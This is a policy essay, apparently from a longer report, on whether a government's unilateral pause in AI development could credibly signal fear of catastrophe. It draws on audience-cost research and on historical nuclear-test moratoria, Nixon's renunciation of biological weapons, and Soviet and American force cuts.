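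A broken AI pledge should be easier to forgive than a broken pledge not to send troops. Sending troops puts soldiers in danger at once, while restarting a training run brings visible commercial benefits and a danger that many people consider remote. But a public that had just lived through a serious AI accident might find the restart more frightening. Patell and Guest also raise the possibility that voters resent wasted resources more than a broken promise alone. If so, a president who had made the country sacrifice a year of progress would have trouble justifying a restart that threw away whatever the sacrifice had gained.

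*Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for making threats and backing down, so party loyalty did not protect him. But the experiment was about looking weak, and Republicans who dislike a president for retreating may not dislike him for ending a pause they never wanted.

Other countries could punish a broken pledge if voters did not. Patell and Guest cite Makito Takei's experiment as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible, although it measured foreign observers' trust rather than voters' anger at home. In 2024, Takei asked 1,515 Americans about an imagined military build-up by China or Japan. Learning that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment to peace lowered their belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and in Japan's by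 0.16. But they remained willing to work with either country on shared concerns.

The difference between China and Japan suggests that a state's rivals will hold a broken pledge against it more than its allies will. If so, the fear of foreign disapproval would do little to keep the United States from ending an AI pause. China would be the most offended, but it already trusts Washington very little, and the allies whose good opinion matters more to American leaders might be relieved.

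### Two commitments that lapsed

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the federal government. It was a mild form of self-binding because it did not limit what they could build. Biden addressed it more to American companies and agencies than to China. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

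Nobody could punish Trump for inconsistency when he revoked Biden's AI executive order, because he had never made the commitment. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, so revoking it kept his word. Biden hadn't broken his own commitment either, and he was no longer in office. Researchers who study audience costs examine what happens to leaders who reverse themselves, but this reversal happened because an election changed the leader.

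This weakens the claim that elections make restraint credible. Fear of losing an election might stop a president from faking a pause, but it doesn't compel an opponent who beats him to keep a pause in place.

The other case involves a company, Anthropic, whose safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

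Customers don't seem to have punished Anthropic much for breaking the pledge. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), citing a single source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Keeping the pledge probably wouldn't have made revenue grow even faster. Customers stood to gain from the reversal, because they generally want better models and a pause would have delayed them.

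A government would face a broader public than a company's customers, including people who fear AI and people who never use it. But government and company pledges are both vulnerable to the argument that restraint is pointless if competitors don't share it. Dropping a pledge also doesn't prove that an organisation has lost its fear. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training that summer, months after it had stopped promising to pause.

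### Public support for limits on AI

If Chaudoin is right, a rival judging whether voters will protect an AI pause should give less weight to the president's promise than to voters' views of AI. Americans have broadly favoured caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

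Both surveys predate the AI incidents of 2026, and Ipsos's online sample in China was more urban and educated than the country. People can also be enthusiastic about AI and still want strict rules for it. Most importantly, it is easier to support a rule that slows development than a pause while a rival keeps developing AI. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would still want the pause after learning that the other country had not joined it, and whether they would vote against a leader who ended it.

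The midterm elections of November 2026 couldn't show whether voters punish broken restraint pledges. Trump had not promised to restrain American AI, and he spoke of "joint guardrails" only after the vote, so a voter who turned against his party over AI was judging his policy, not a broken pledge.

Public support makes a pause more durable, because a leader who ends it will offend the people who wanted it. But it also makes the pause weaker evidence that the leader is afraid, because an unafraid leader might adopt a popular measure to win votes. A government trying to prove its fear would therefore do best with a pause that loses it support at the start and gains defenders later, perhaps as companies and agencies adapt to it.

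### Washington and Beijing compared

Outsiders can observe more in the United States. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs depend on a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded or failed. American reporters, legislators and company employees could expose a secret training run during a pause. Chinese officials could also follow the resulting political dispute and judge whether the president was in trouble.

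But when a country argues about a pause in public, foreign observers also hear from the people who want to end it. A Chinese analyst could read their speeches and estimate how soon they might take power. Trump cannot run for a third term, so voters could punish his party for a broken pledge but could not vote him out.

China's system is better than America's at keeping the same person in charge. Xi has led the Communist Party since 2012. If he promised a three-year pause, he would have a good chance of still being in office when it ended, while an American president might not. Xi would also have to answer for the promise himself, to the extent that anyone in China could hold him accountable.

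That qualification matters because Chinese censors could keep a violation out of the news, and citizens can't punish what they don't know about. Senior officials might know, but they might also have ordered the violation. A leader who stays in office may also change policy. In December 2022, after years of defending its "zero-COVID" restrictions, China abandoned most of them within weeks, and Xi stayed in power.

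The two governments are therefore likely to distrust each other's pledges for different reasons. An American official would want to know whether China was still keeping its promise, which inspectors could help to establish. A Chinese official might be fairly confident that the United States was keeping its promise today but doubt that the next president would. Inspectors can't help with that doubt, so Washington would have to show that both parties supported the pause, or make the pause hard for a president to cancel alone.

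## The historical record: unilateral pauses in nuclear testing

Governments have stopped nuclear tests without a treaty several times, usually saying that they wanted to reduce a danger to everyone. Their rivals had to decide whether to believe them, as a rival would if a government paused its AI programme. Many of the secret papers about these pauses are now public, so historians can compare what leaders promised with what they wanted in private.

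A nuclear test shows weapons designers whether a warhead works. A government that stops testing keeps its existing weapons but gives up much of its progress on new ones. Nuclear powers have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

### The parallel moratoria of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Many were in the atmosphere, and their radioactive fallout frightened people around the world.

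On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the other nuclear powers to follow. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so President Dwight Eisenhower called the announcement a gimmick. In August, with the American series almost over, he offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, the day talks on a permanent ban were to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did too. Both sides then hurried to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union, whose own pause had gone unanswered for six months, resumed testing at the end of September. The United States held 37 tests in the last seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, but Eisenhower kept to his pause.

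The pause did little to slow weapons research at first, because designers on both sides had months of fresh results to study. It slowed them more as it went on, and in 1959 Time magazine reported that it was seriously hindering American research on compact weapons with less fallout. Eisenhower extended the pause by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's warheads. At the end of the year he declared the United States free to test again, but promised to give notice first.

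Each side could detect the other's large atmospheric tests from abroad by collecting radioactive debris. Small underground tests were much harder to detect. Experts from East and West had proposed a network of roughly 170 monitoring stations on land, but American scientists then worked out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. The United States and Britain pressed for international inspections, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, saw inspectors as likely spies.

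It was also unclear what counted as a test. American scientists continued small laboratory experiments during the moratorium, and on 7 August 1961 President Kennedy approved raising these to one ton, according to the list of declassified papers in *August 1961*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

Neither side took the other's restraint as proof of good faith. Whether to resume testing dominated arms control discussions early in Kennedy's presidency, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In the summer of 1961, a panel of scientists told Kennedy that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, but they had no evidence that it had.

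The Soviet Union was preparing to test openly. For months Khrushchev had vowed not to be the first to resume, according to Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961). But in July he told his weapons scientists that tests would start again in the autumn, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected in vain. The first test took place on 1 September. Nearly 60 more followed in just over two months, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons (50 million tonnes of TNT).

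Khrushchev said that his government had resumed nuclear testing "with an aching heart" because the West was threatening war over Germany, according to *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. The decision did him little harm abroad. Leaders of non-aligned countries, meeting in Belgrade that week, sent the same appeal for talks to Khrushchev and Kennedy.

The White House had asked on 8 August for a standby plan to resume testing, but the United States was less prepared than the Soviet Union. It conducted a small underground test on 15 September and didn't begin a new atmospheric series until the following April. The Soviet Union had gained nearly eight months by preparing in secret while its promise was still in force.

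The moratorium lasted almost three years, yet it was poor evidence of fear. Eisenhower's government wanted to limit fallout, but it also wanted to satisfy its allies and slow the Soviet weapons programme. A government that cared only about slowing the Soviet programme would also have had good reason to pause.

### Osgood's plan and Kennedy's pledge of 1963

In 1962 Charles Osgood published a full version of his plan for small steps, which he called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. A government following it would:

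- announce each step in advance and invite the rival to respond in any way it liked
- carry out the step on schedule even if the rival had promised nothing
- choose steps that the rival could check
- keep enough weapons to defend itself throughout
- take larger steps if the rival responded, and continue with small ones for some time if it didn't.

Osgood wanted repeated small steps to prove what a single large sacrifice might. But his plan required steps that left the country safe, which limited what each one could prove, because an ambitious state could take such steps too.

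Kennedy tried something like this on 10 June 1963, when he said in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The pledge gave up very little, because the United States had finished a series of more than 30 explosions over the Pacific the previous November and could still test underground.

However, Kennedy's pledge not to test in the atmosphere was easy to check. Debris from an atmospheric test drifts across borders, so the Soviet Union could detect a violation without inspectors.

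According to The Nation's *JFK's Presidential Courage*, Kennedy had to convince Khrushchev of his good faith and his ability to turn good intentions into policy. He used the magazine editor Norman Cousins as an informal messenger. Khrushchev responded well to Kennedy's speech. Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and within days Khrushchev announced a halt to strategic bomber production. The two governments agreed on an emergency communications link on 20 June. On 5 August, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

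The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* credits Kennedy's halt with leading quickly to the treaty. The halt probably helped, but in the speech announcing it, Kennedy also said that Khrushchev had already agreed to high-level talks in Moscow. Both leaders had been through the Cuban Missile Crisis eight months earlier, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Because Khrushchev had these other reasons to make a deal, it is hard to tell how much the pledge changed his mind.

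In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1970) assessed the episode as a test of Osgood's approach. He found that the Soviet Union answered American gestures with its own and that tension fell. But most of the steps mattered more psychologically than militarily, and neither side gave up anything that would limit its options later. The exchange slowed in the autumn, before it reached the larger, riskier steps that would have properly tested Osgood's plan.

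The treaty required little of either country. Both moved their tests underground, and the United States conducted about two-thirds of its tests after signing. Some underground explosions leaked radioactive gas across borders. The two governments kept their complaints quiet under a tacit "gentleman's agreement", according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2013). They evidently cared more about preserving the treaty than about embarrassing each other.

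The National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* notes that Washington originally wanted a ban partly because it feared fallout and partly because it wanted to limit Soviet nuclear advances. The 1963 pledge is therefore a better example of how a visible step that requires little sacrifice can help two willing governments reach a deal than of how one government can prove its fear.

### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985 to 1987

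Mikhail Gorbachev went further. The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear explosions on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. It had held 27 tests in 1984 and ten in the first seven months of 1985. Gorbachev first set an end date of 1 January 1986, then extended the pause four times while the United States carried on:

| Date of extension | New limit |
|---|---|
| January 1986 | 31 March 1986 |
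| March 1986 | Until the next American test |
| May 1986, after American tests and the Chernobyl nuclear accident | 6 August 1986 |
| August 1986 | 1 January 1987 |

The United States held more than 20 tests during the Soviet pause.

Washington argued that the pause required little sacrifice because the Soviet Union had already tested its newest warheads, while the United States was still modernising. Even Time called the freeze "rather self-serving". The argument was reasonable in August 1985 but weakened with each extension. Gorbachev gave the reason when he announced the last one, saying that a country can't improve its nuclear weapons without tests, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported. By then his scientists had missed a year of testing while their American counterparts continued.

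Gorbachev also offered to make the pause easier to check. In November 1985 he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's nominal parliament, that a test ban might allow some international verification, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The next month he wrote to President Ronald Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt. The Soviet Union had refused for 25 years to let foreigners look around its most sensitive military sites. Time reported that the administration, which had ignored the moratorium since July, suddenly began listening.

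Private scientists began monitoring in the Soviet Union before any government inspectors did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations around each country's main test site. American seismologists brought instruments to Kazakhstan, and the first of three stations began recording in July at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. The hard local rock carried high-frequency vibrations well, which made small explosions easier to detect. The scientists confirmed this in 1987 by recording chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes.

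The stations addressed the main technical excuse for doubting the pause, which was that distant instruments could detect large tests but might miss small ones. Accepting the stations was also a small sacrifice, because they gave foreigners access to an area that Soviet officials had kept closed. But when Soviet testing resumed, the authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions.

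American officials remained unimpressed. When Gorbachev announced the last extension, a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was "not in our security interests". Two days later FBIS (1986), the US government's foreign broadcast monitoring service, judged that Gorbachev's speech seemed designed mainly to appeal to American and West European critics of Reagan's position. Reagan had replied to Gorbachev in February without agreeing to join the moratorium, according to the Nuclear Museum. Gorbachev always believed that the West had dismissed his disarmament programme as propaganda, the National Security Archive reports.

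The pause did have propaganda value. In August 1985 Time's *Disarming Tiff* described Washington's refusal to join it as an unexpected public relations advantage for Moscow. But a leader can seek good publicity for acting against a danger he also fears. The historian Vladislav Zubok argues that fear of nuclear disaster was an important reason for Gorbachev to disarm. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, he quotes Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, recalling that leading scientists had warned them of such a disaster. If Zubok is right, Washington saw a sincere signal that required a growing sacrifice, and largely discounted it.

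The State Department's answer also shows why a refusal to join a pause is weak evidence that a rival doubts the pausing government's sincerity. Reagan's officials wanted tests to maintain and improve American weapons, whether or not Gorbachev was sincere. A rival might be convinced that a government fears AI catastrophe and still refuse to slow down, because it doesn't share the fear or thinks it has a good chance of winning the race.

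The United States tested again on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February. Gorbachev had paused testing for almost 19 months, and the United States had not paused in return.

### Whether the signal worked later

Relations improved quickly after that. In the month that testing resumed, Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately from other weapons, and the two sides signed a treaty eliminating those missiles in December. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Arguments over Soviet cheating had kept the US Senate from approving a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. The experiment helped settle how to measure those tests, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

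The moratorium may have contributed in three ways. It gave Gorbachev a record of keeping a promise even when his rival gave him excuses to break it, and a survey by Cebul and colleagues found that a good record made assurances more believable. It led to the seismic stations, the first case in which military secrecy gave way to measurement. It also influenced American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year if the Soviet Union kept its pause. The House dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev that October.

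A series of dismissed signals could add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American official began by thinking there was a 10% chance that Gorbachev was sincere, and that a sincere leader was 1.5 times as likely as an insincere one to make each extension. After four extensions, the official should have put the chance at 36%. Despite this large change, insincerity would still have seemed more likely, so the official might have kept opposing a test ban and shown no sign of the change. This calculation treats the extensions as independent. A cynic who thought Gorbachev was simply prolonging one publicity campaign would have learned much less from the fourth extension than from the first.

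But the moratorium doesn't deserve most of the credit for what came later. The treaty on medium-range missiles followed large Soviet concessions in the negotiations. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single package of agreements and accepted the loss of its newly deployed SS-23 missiles. Even after that, the incoming administration of George H. W. Bush was slow to respond to the unilateral troop cuts that Gorbachev announced in 1988. The moratorium shows that a failed signal can prepare the way for later ones, but a government that needs its rival to slow down within a year or two couldn't rely on this.

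### The moratoria of 1991 and 1992

Gorbachev announced another moratorium, for one year, on 5 October 1991. The Soviet Union gave up little by doing so, since it hadn't tested for almost a year and Kazakhstan had closed the Semipalatinsk test site in August after large public protests. The Soviet Union was also breaking up. Russia inherited the moratorium, and its president, Boris Yeltsin, extended it. France suspended its tests in April 1992.

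The last American test took place on 23 September 1992. Congress wrote the moratorium that followed into a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed despite objecting to that part, although TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing* credits him with imposing it. The law stopped tests for nine months, then allowed a small number for safety and reliability until 1996. President Bill Clinton extended the pause rather than carry out those tests.

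The United States had less to lose from a testing moratorium than any other country. It had already conducted 1,054 tests, and it replaced further tests with computer simulations and experiments too small to start a nuclear chain reaction. Experts told Losey (2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. Because the American moratorium preserved a lead, it was weak evidence of fear, although it may have been a wise policy.

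Monitors still had difficulty detecting small explosions, but a worldwide network could reliably detect larger ones. China conducted seven more tests after the American pause began, and France broke its own moratorium in 1995 to conduct six. Clinton kept the American pause anyway. All five established nuclear powers then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only countries known to have tested since.

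The treaty still isn't in force, because 44 listed countries with nuclear technology must all ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. In late October 2025 Trump ordered his government to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, confirmed that this could include small nuclear explosions (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*).

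Yeaw accused China of holding a secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. Washington put its size at 10 tonnes, according to HotNews.ro's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino”*. The international monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, 50 times as large, and its data on the event are inconclusive. On-site inspections could settle the matter, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force.

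On 24 September 2026 Russia said that it was still observing the moratorium it inherited from the Soviet Union, Interfax reported. It also repeated President Vladimir Putin's warning that Russia would respond if the United States or another treaty member held a full nuclear test. Russian officials have orders to prepare the test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya as a precaution, according to Kommersant. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to the agency responsible for American warheads (NNSA, 2026). The explosives were in a large cavity about 300 metres down, which imitated a method of muffling nuclear tests that had worried American scientists in the 1950s (Türkiye Gazetesi, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*). The United States hasn't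 made clear whether it will resume nuclear explosions.

### What separated the pauses

The cases differ most in what the pausing side had just finished and whether it carried on alone.

| Pause | Recent tests by the pausing side | Rival's tests during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pause, 1958–61 | 37 American tests in the last seven weeks | None known after November 1958, until the Soviet resumption |
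| American pause in the atmosphere, 1963 | More than 30 over the Pacific in 1962 | None before the treaty |
| Soviet pause, 1985–87 | 10 in the first seven months of 1985 | More than 20 American tests |
| Soviet and Russian pause from 1991 | None for almost a year | A few American tests, until September 1992 |
| American pause from 1992 | Six in 1992 | None confirmed in Russia, seven in China |

A government that pauses just after a series of tests gives up little at first, so the second year of a pause is better evidence for a rival than the announcement. Gorbachev's first moratorium is the best evidence of fear in the table because it continued for so long while his main rival tested, but it was also the least successful at getting that rival to stop. The pauses that led to treaties came when both sides had little to lose by stopping, which made agreement easier but also made the pauses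 weaker evidence of fear.

AI developers have gaps between large training runs, much as nuclear states had gaps between test series. A company that has just trained a new model may spend months improving it and selling access before it needs another large run. If a government announced a pause at the start of such a gap, its rival would reasonably wait to see whether the pause outlasted the gap.

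### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All these pauses depended on the risk that cheating would be detected. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and one in the atmosphere also spreads debris that other countries can collect. Training an AI model does neither, so most training runs are more like today's tiny, disputed nuclear tests than the atmospheric tests Kennedy gave up. Gorbachev needed foreign instruments on Soviet soil to remove doubts about small explosions, but an AI pause might need foreign access to check even the largest runs.

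A test pause also left every existing warhead in place, so neither superpower risked its basic defence by stopping. An AI pause would hold back a technology that companies sell and armies use. That is a bigger sacrifice, so it may be more convincing, but it is also harder to sustain. Chinese companies can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs, whereas a country can't learn to build a much better bomb just by buying its rival's latest one.

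In 1961, the Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume nuclear testing, and a government could make similar preparations during an AI pause. It could collect chips and data and plan its next training run without breaking its promise, then restart with a lead.

A government could copy Kennedy by pausing an activity that its rival can observe. It might stop building large data centres, because satellites can photograph construction sites. Training on the chips it already has could still continue out of sight, much as nuclear tests continued underground after 1963.

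## The historical record: weapons and forces given up unilaterally

A government that pauses nuclear tests can restart them within months, as the Soviet Union did in 1961. Destroying weapons or disbanding army units takes longer to undo, so an ambitious state would find it harder to fake restraint this way and then reverse it early.

But governments tend to give up the weapons they want least, so a permanent measure can still be a cheap one.

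### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He said such weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and governments now say similar things about AI. In the same statement, Nixon (1969) supported the aims of a British draft treaty to ban biological warfare.

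The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). American and foreign reporters watched the disposal.

The decision followed a six-month review, which concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter or answer an attack. When the National Security Council met a week before the announcement, it discussed mainly chemical weapons, according to the official summary in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, so the biological ones were probably easier to give up. Nixon kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation, as the department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* records.

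Some experts dispute that the biological weapons were useless. Christopher Davis, a former British intelligence officer, told PBS that the American programme was highly successful and that Washington dismantled it at its peak for political reasons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that secret American field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a massive scale. It describes Nixon's announcement as a misleading message to other countries that such weapons weren't worth having, sent because American planners feared poorer states would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb".

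These accounts are consistent if the weapons worked but added little to an enormous nuclear arsenal. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the government to abandon them, said in PBS's *Plague War* that their spread could only harm the United States. An American government that didn't particularly fear losing control of germs would therefore have had good reason to make the same announcement. Although the gesture was large and visible, observers couldn't tell from it whether the government was afraid of the weapons or was protecting its nuclear advantage.

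### What Moscow did next

The Soviet Union opposed a separate ban on biological weapons until 1971. It negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States, and the two countries dropped the British draft's provisions for on-site verification and its ban on research. Governments signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

Leitenberg writes that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The programme grew to 40–50 facilities and a large test site. At least seven or eight of its plants were kept ready for war and together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them.

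Nixon's signal plainly failed to stop this, but the reason is less clear. The Soviet papers on the decision remain secret, so in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) had to infer the motives largely from interviews, memoirs and what is known of other Soviet weapons decisions.

There is good evidence that many people inside the Soviet programme thought the Americans were lying. Former Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they had to attend KGB briefings on continuing American weapons research. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and afterwards complained that it had been superficial.

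The suspicion persisted. In December 1991, Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, joined a 13-member delegation to Fort Detrick, the former centre of the American programme. Before they left Moscow, the head of Alibek's organisation told a colleague to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons, whatever they saw. Alibek recalls in *Biohazard* that Soviet military intelligence had pointed out a circular building as a possible test chamber. The visitors insisted on seeing it and found a pile of grey powder. A colonel tasted it, and it was road salt. Another officer climbed onto a laboratory bench and began removing ceiling tiles.

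American agencies also gave Moscow reason to doubt Nixon's announcement. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research since 1965. After the announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that a secret American weapons programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year.

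Historians disagree about how much harm the deception did, and Leitenberg's own published views differ in emphasis. He and Zilinskas suggested in their history that it might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception hadn't affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. It could have increased the anthrax work without causing that decision. There is no mention of the deception in Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, but these begin 15 years too late to settle the question.

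Some top Soviet officials probably did believe that the United States had stopped. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials, who saw the raw reports, would have known. Soviet intelligence never found a place where an American programme might have continued. But military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals win money for weapons, and few people outside it could check its claims.

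Two men had reasons to promote the suspicion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up in genetic engineering and found it easier to get funding for weapons than for medicine. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological weapons programme, needed to save it from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Zilinskas believes Smirnov probably argued that Washington had only moved its programme from the army to companies and universities. Closing army laboratories couldn't disprove this. A rival government could make the same argument about AI if a state closed its own laboratory while its private companies kept working.

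Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, and that may even have helped his cause for a while. The Soviet programme was stagnating in the late 1960s, and the military command considered ending it. Zilinskas suggests that the American judgement that biological weapons were not militarily useful may have strengthened the Soviet officials who agreed. They would have taken Nixon's decision as evidence about the weapons' usefulness, whether or not it also showed American fear.

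It can also be argued that the Soviet leadership believed Nixon and exploited his restraint. If the Americans had really stopped, new Soviet biological agents could surprise an enemy with no defence against them, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, which made the programme easier to hide. Zilinskas lists both surprise and secrecy among the programme's attractions. But Soviet planners also had China in mind, and their programme dated from 1928, long before any American one, so they might have expanded it whatever Nixon did.

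The most likely explanation combines these. Some senior officials knew that the Americans had stopped, many people below them didn't, and those who wanted a larger programme benefited from the confusion. The evidence doesn't show that anyone in Moscow thought Nixon had given up too little.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its forces without asking for anything in return. It would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Soviet forces in those countries would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks, as well as units trained for river crossings and assault landings. The army would give up 10,000 tanks across the European part of the Soviet Union and its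 allies' territory.

Andrew Kydd treats these cuts as a central example of costly reassurance, mainly because of what Gorbachev cut. NATO most feared a surprise armoured attack through Germany, for which the Soviet army would need tanks and bridging equipment close to the border. A government that wanted only to defend itself could spare many of these, but one planning an attack could not. The cuts therefore came close to meeting Kydd's condition that a step must require a sacrifice that a trustworthy state would accept and an exploitative one would not.

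The Soviet Union remained quite safe. It kept its nuclear weapons, and by NATO's count the Warsaw Pact had about 51,500 tanks in Europe against NATO's 16,400. After giving up 10,000, the Pact would still have had two and a half times as many as NATO. The remaining tanks would have been worse placed for a surprise attack, but a sceptic could still cite that ratio as proof that nothing had changed.

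American officials had not expected the cuts. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told a Senate committee on the day of the speech that if his office had predicted anything like this, people would have called for his head. The cuts were more informative because officials had thought a typical Soviet leader wouldn't make them.

Even so, American views changed slowly. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, said that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. In an intelligence estimate that April, some analysts thought the new Soviet policy was a tactic to gain breathing space for a failing economy, while others saw a fundamental change of thinking. A hostile government that needed to save money might well have made the same cuts to its army.

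Analysts agreed more easily on what the Soviet army could do. In September 1989 another estimate concluded that NATO would have significantly more warning of an attack than analysts had assumed in 1984. This fits the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that American intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions largely by military capabilities, while Reagan relied more on his meetings with Gorbachev. The cuts could make NATO safer even before its members agreed on why Gorbachev had made them.

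Washington responded in kind within six months. In May 1989 President Bush proposed that each superpower limit its forces in Europe to 275,000 troops, and in November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. By then Gorbachev had also let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe, a much bigger sacrifice, so it is hard to say how much the troop cuts achieved on their own.

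Eastern Europe's revolutions also made the withdrawals much harder to reverse. Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply, instead of destroying them. It could have brought them back by train, but the new governments in Prague and Budapest wouldn't have wanted them back.

Gorbachev was honest about tanks but not about biological weapons. Between May 1990 and July 1991, Leitenberg writes, American and British leaders and officials pressed him and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to close the Soviet biological weapons programme. Politburo documents prove that he knew about it, yet he repeatedly denied that it existed. Real cuts to one weapon may therefore reveal little about what a government is doing with another. A government could accept real limits on commercial AI and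 still hide a military project.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control the thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across the Soviet republics. A treaty would have taken years, so on 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited Moscow to do the same.

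Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, and to withdraw the warheads of air-defence missiles. He also took bombers and some long-range missiles off alert. In January 1992 Yeltsin also promised to destroy a third of the tactical warheads from Soviet ships and half of those for aircraft and air-defence missiles.

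Both sides did much of this quickly. The United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea by the end of 1991 and from the navy's surface ships by the middle of 1992. Russia said in May 1992 that it had brought home all the tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics.

Neither government ever let the other verify that it had destroyed the warheads. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from about 12,000 warheads to more than 21,000. Russia later said it had cut the arsenal by three-quarters, which could have left it with anything from 3,000 to more than 5,000. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said there was considerable concern that Russia hadn't entirely kept its promises.

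Bush's offer required little sacrifice. With the Warsaw Pact gone, many of the American artillery shells in Europe could have hit only Germany or its newly friendly neighbours. But Bush didn't need to prove much, because Gorbachev also had reason to fear losing control of Soviet weapons. The American steps made it easier for him to collect those weapons without appearing to disarm alone.

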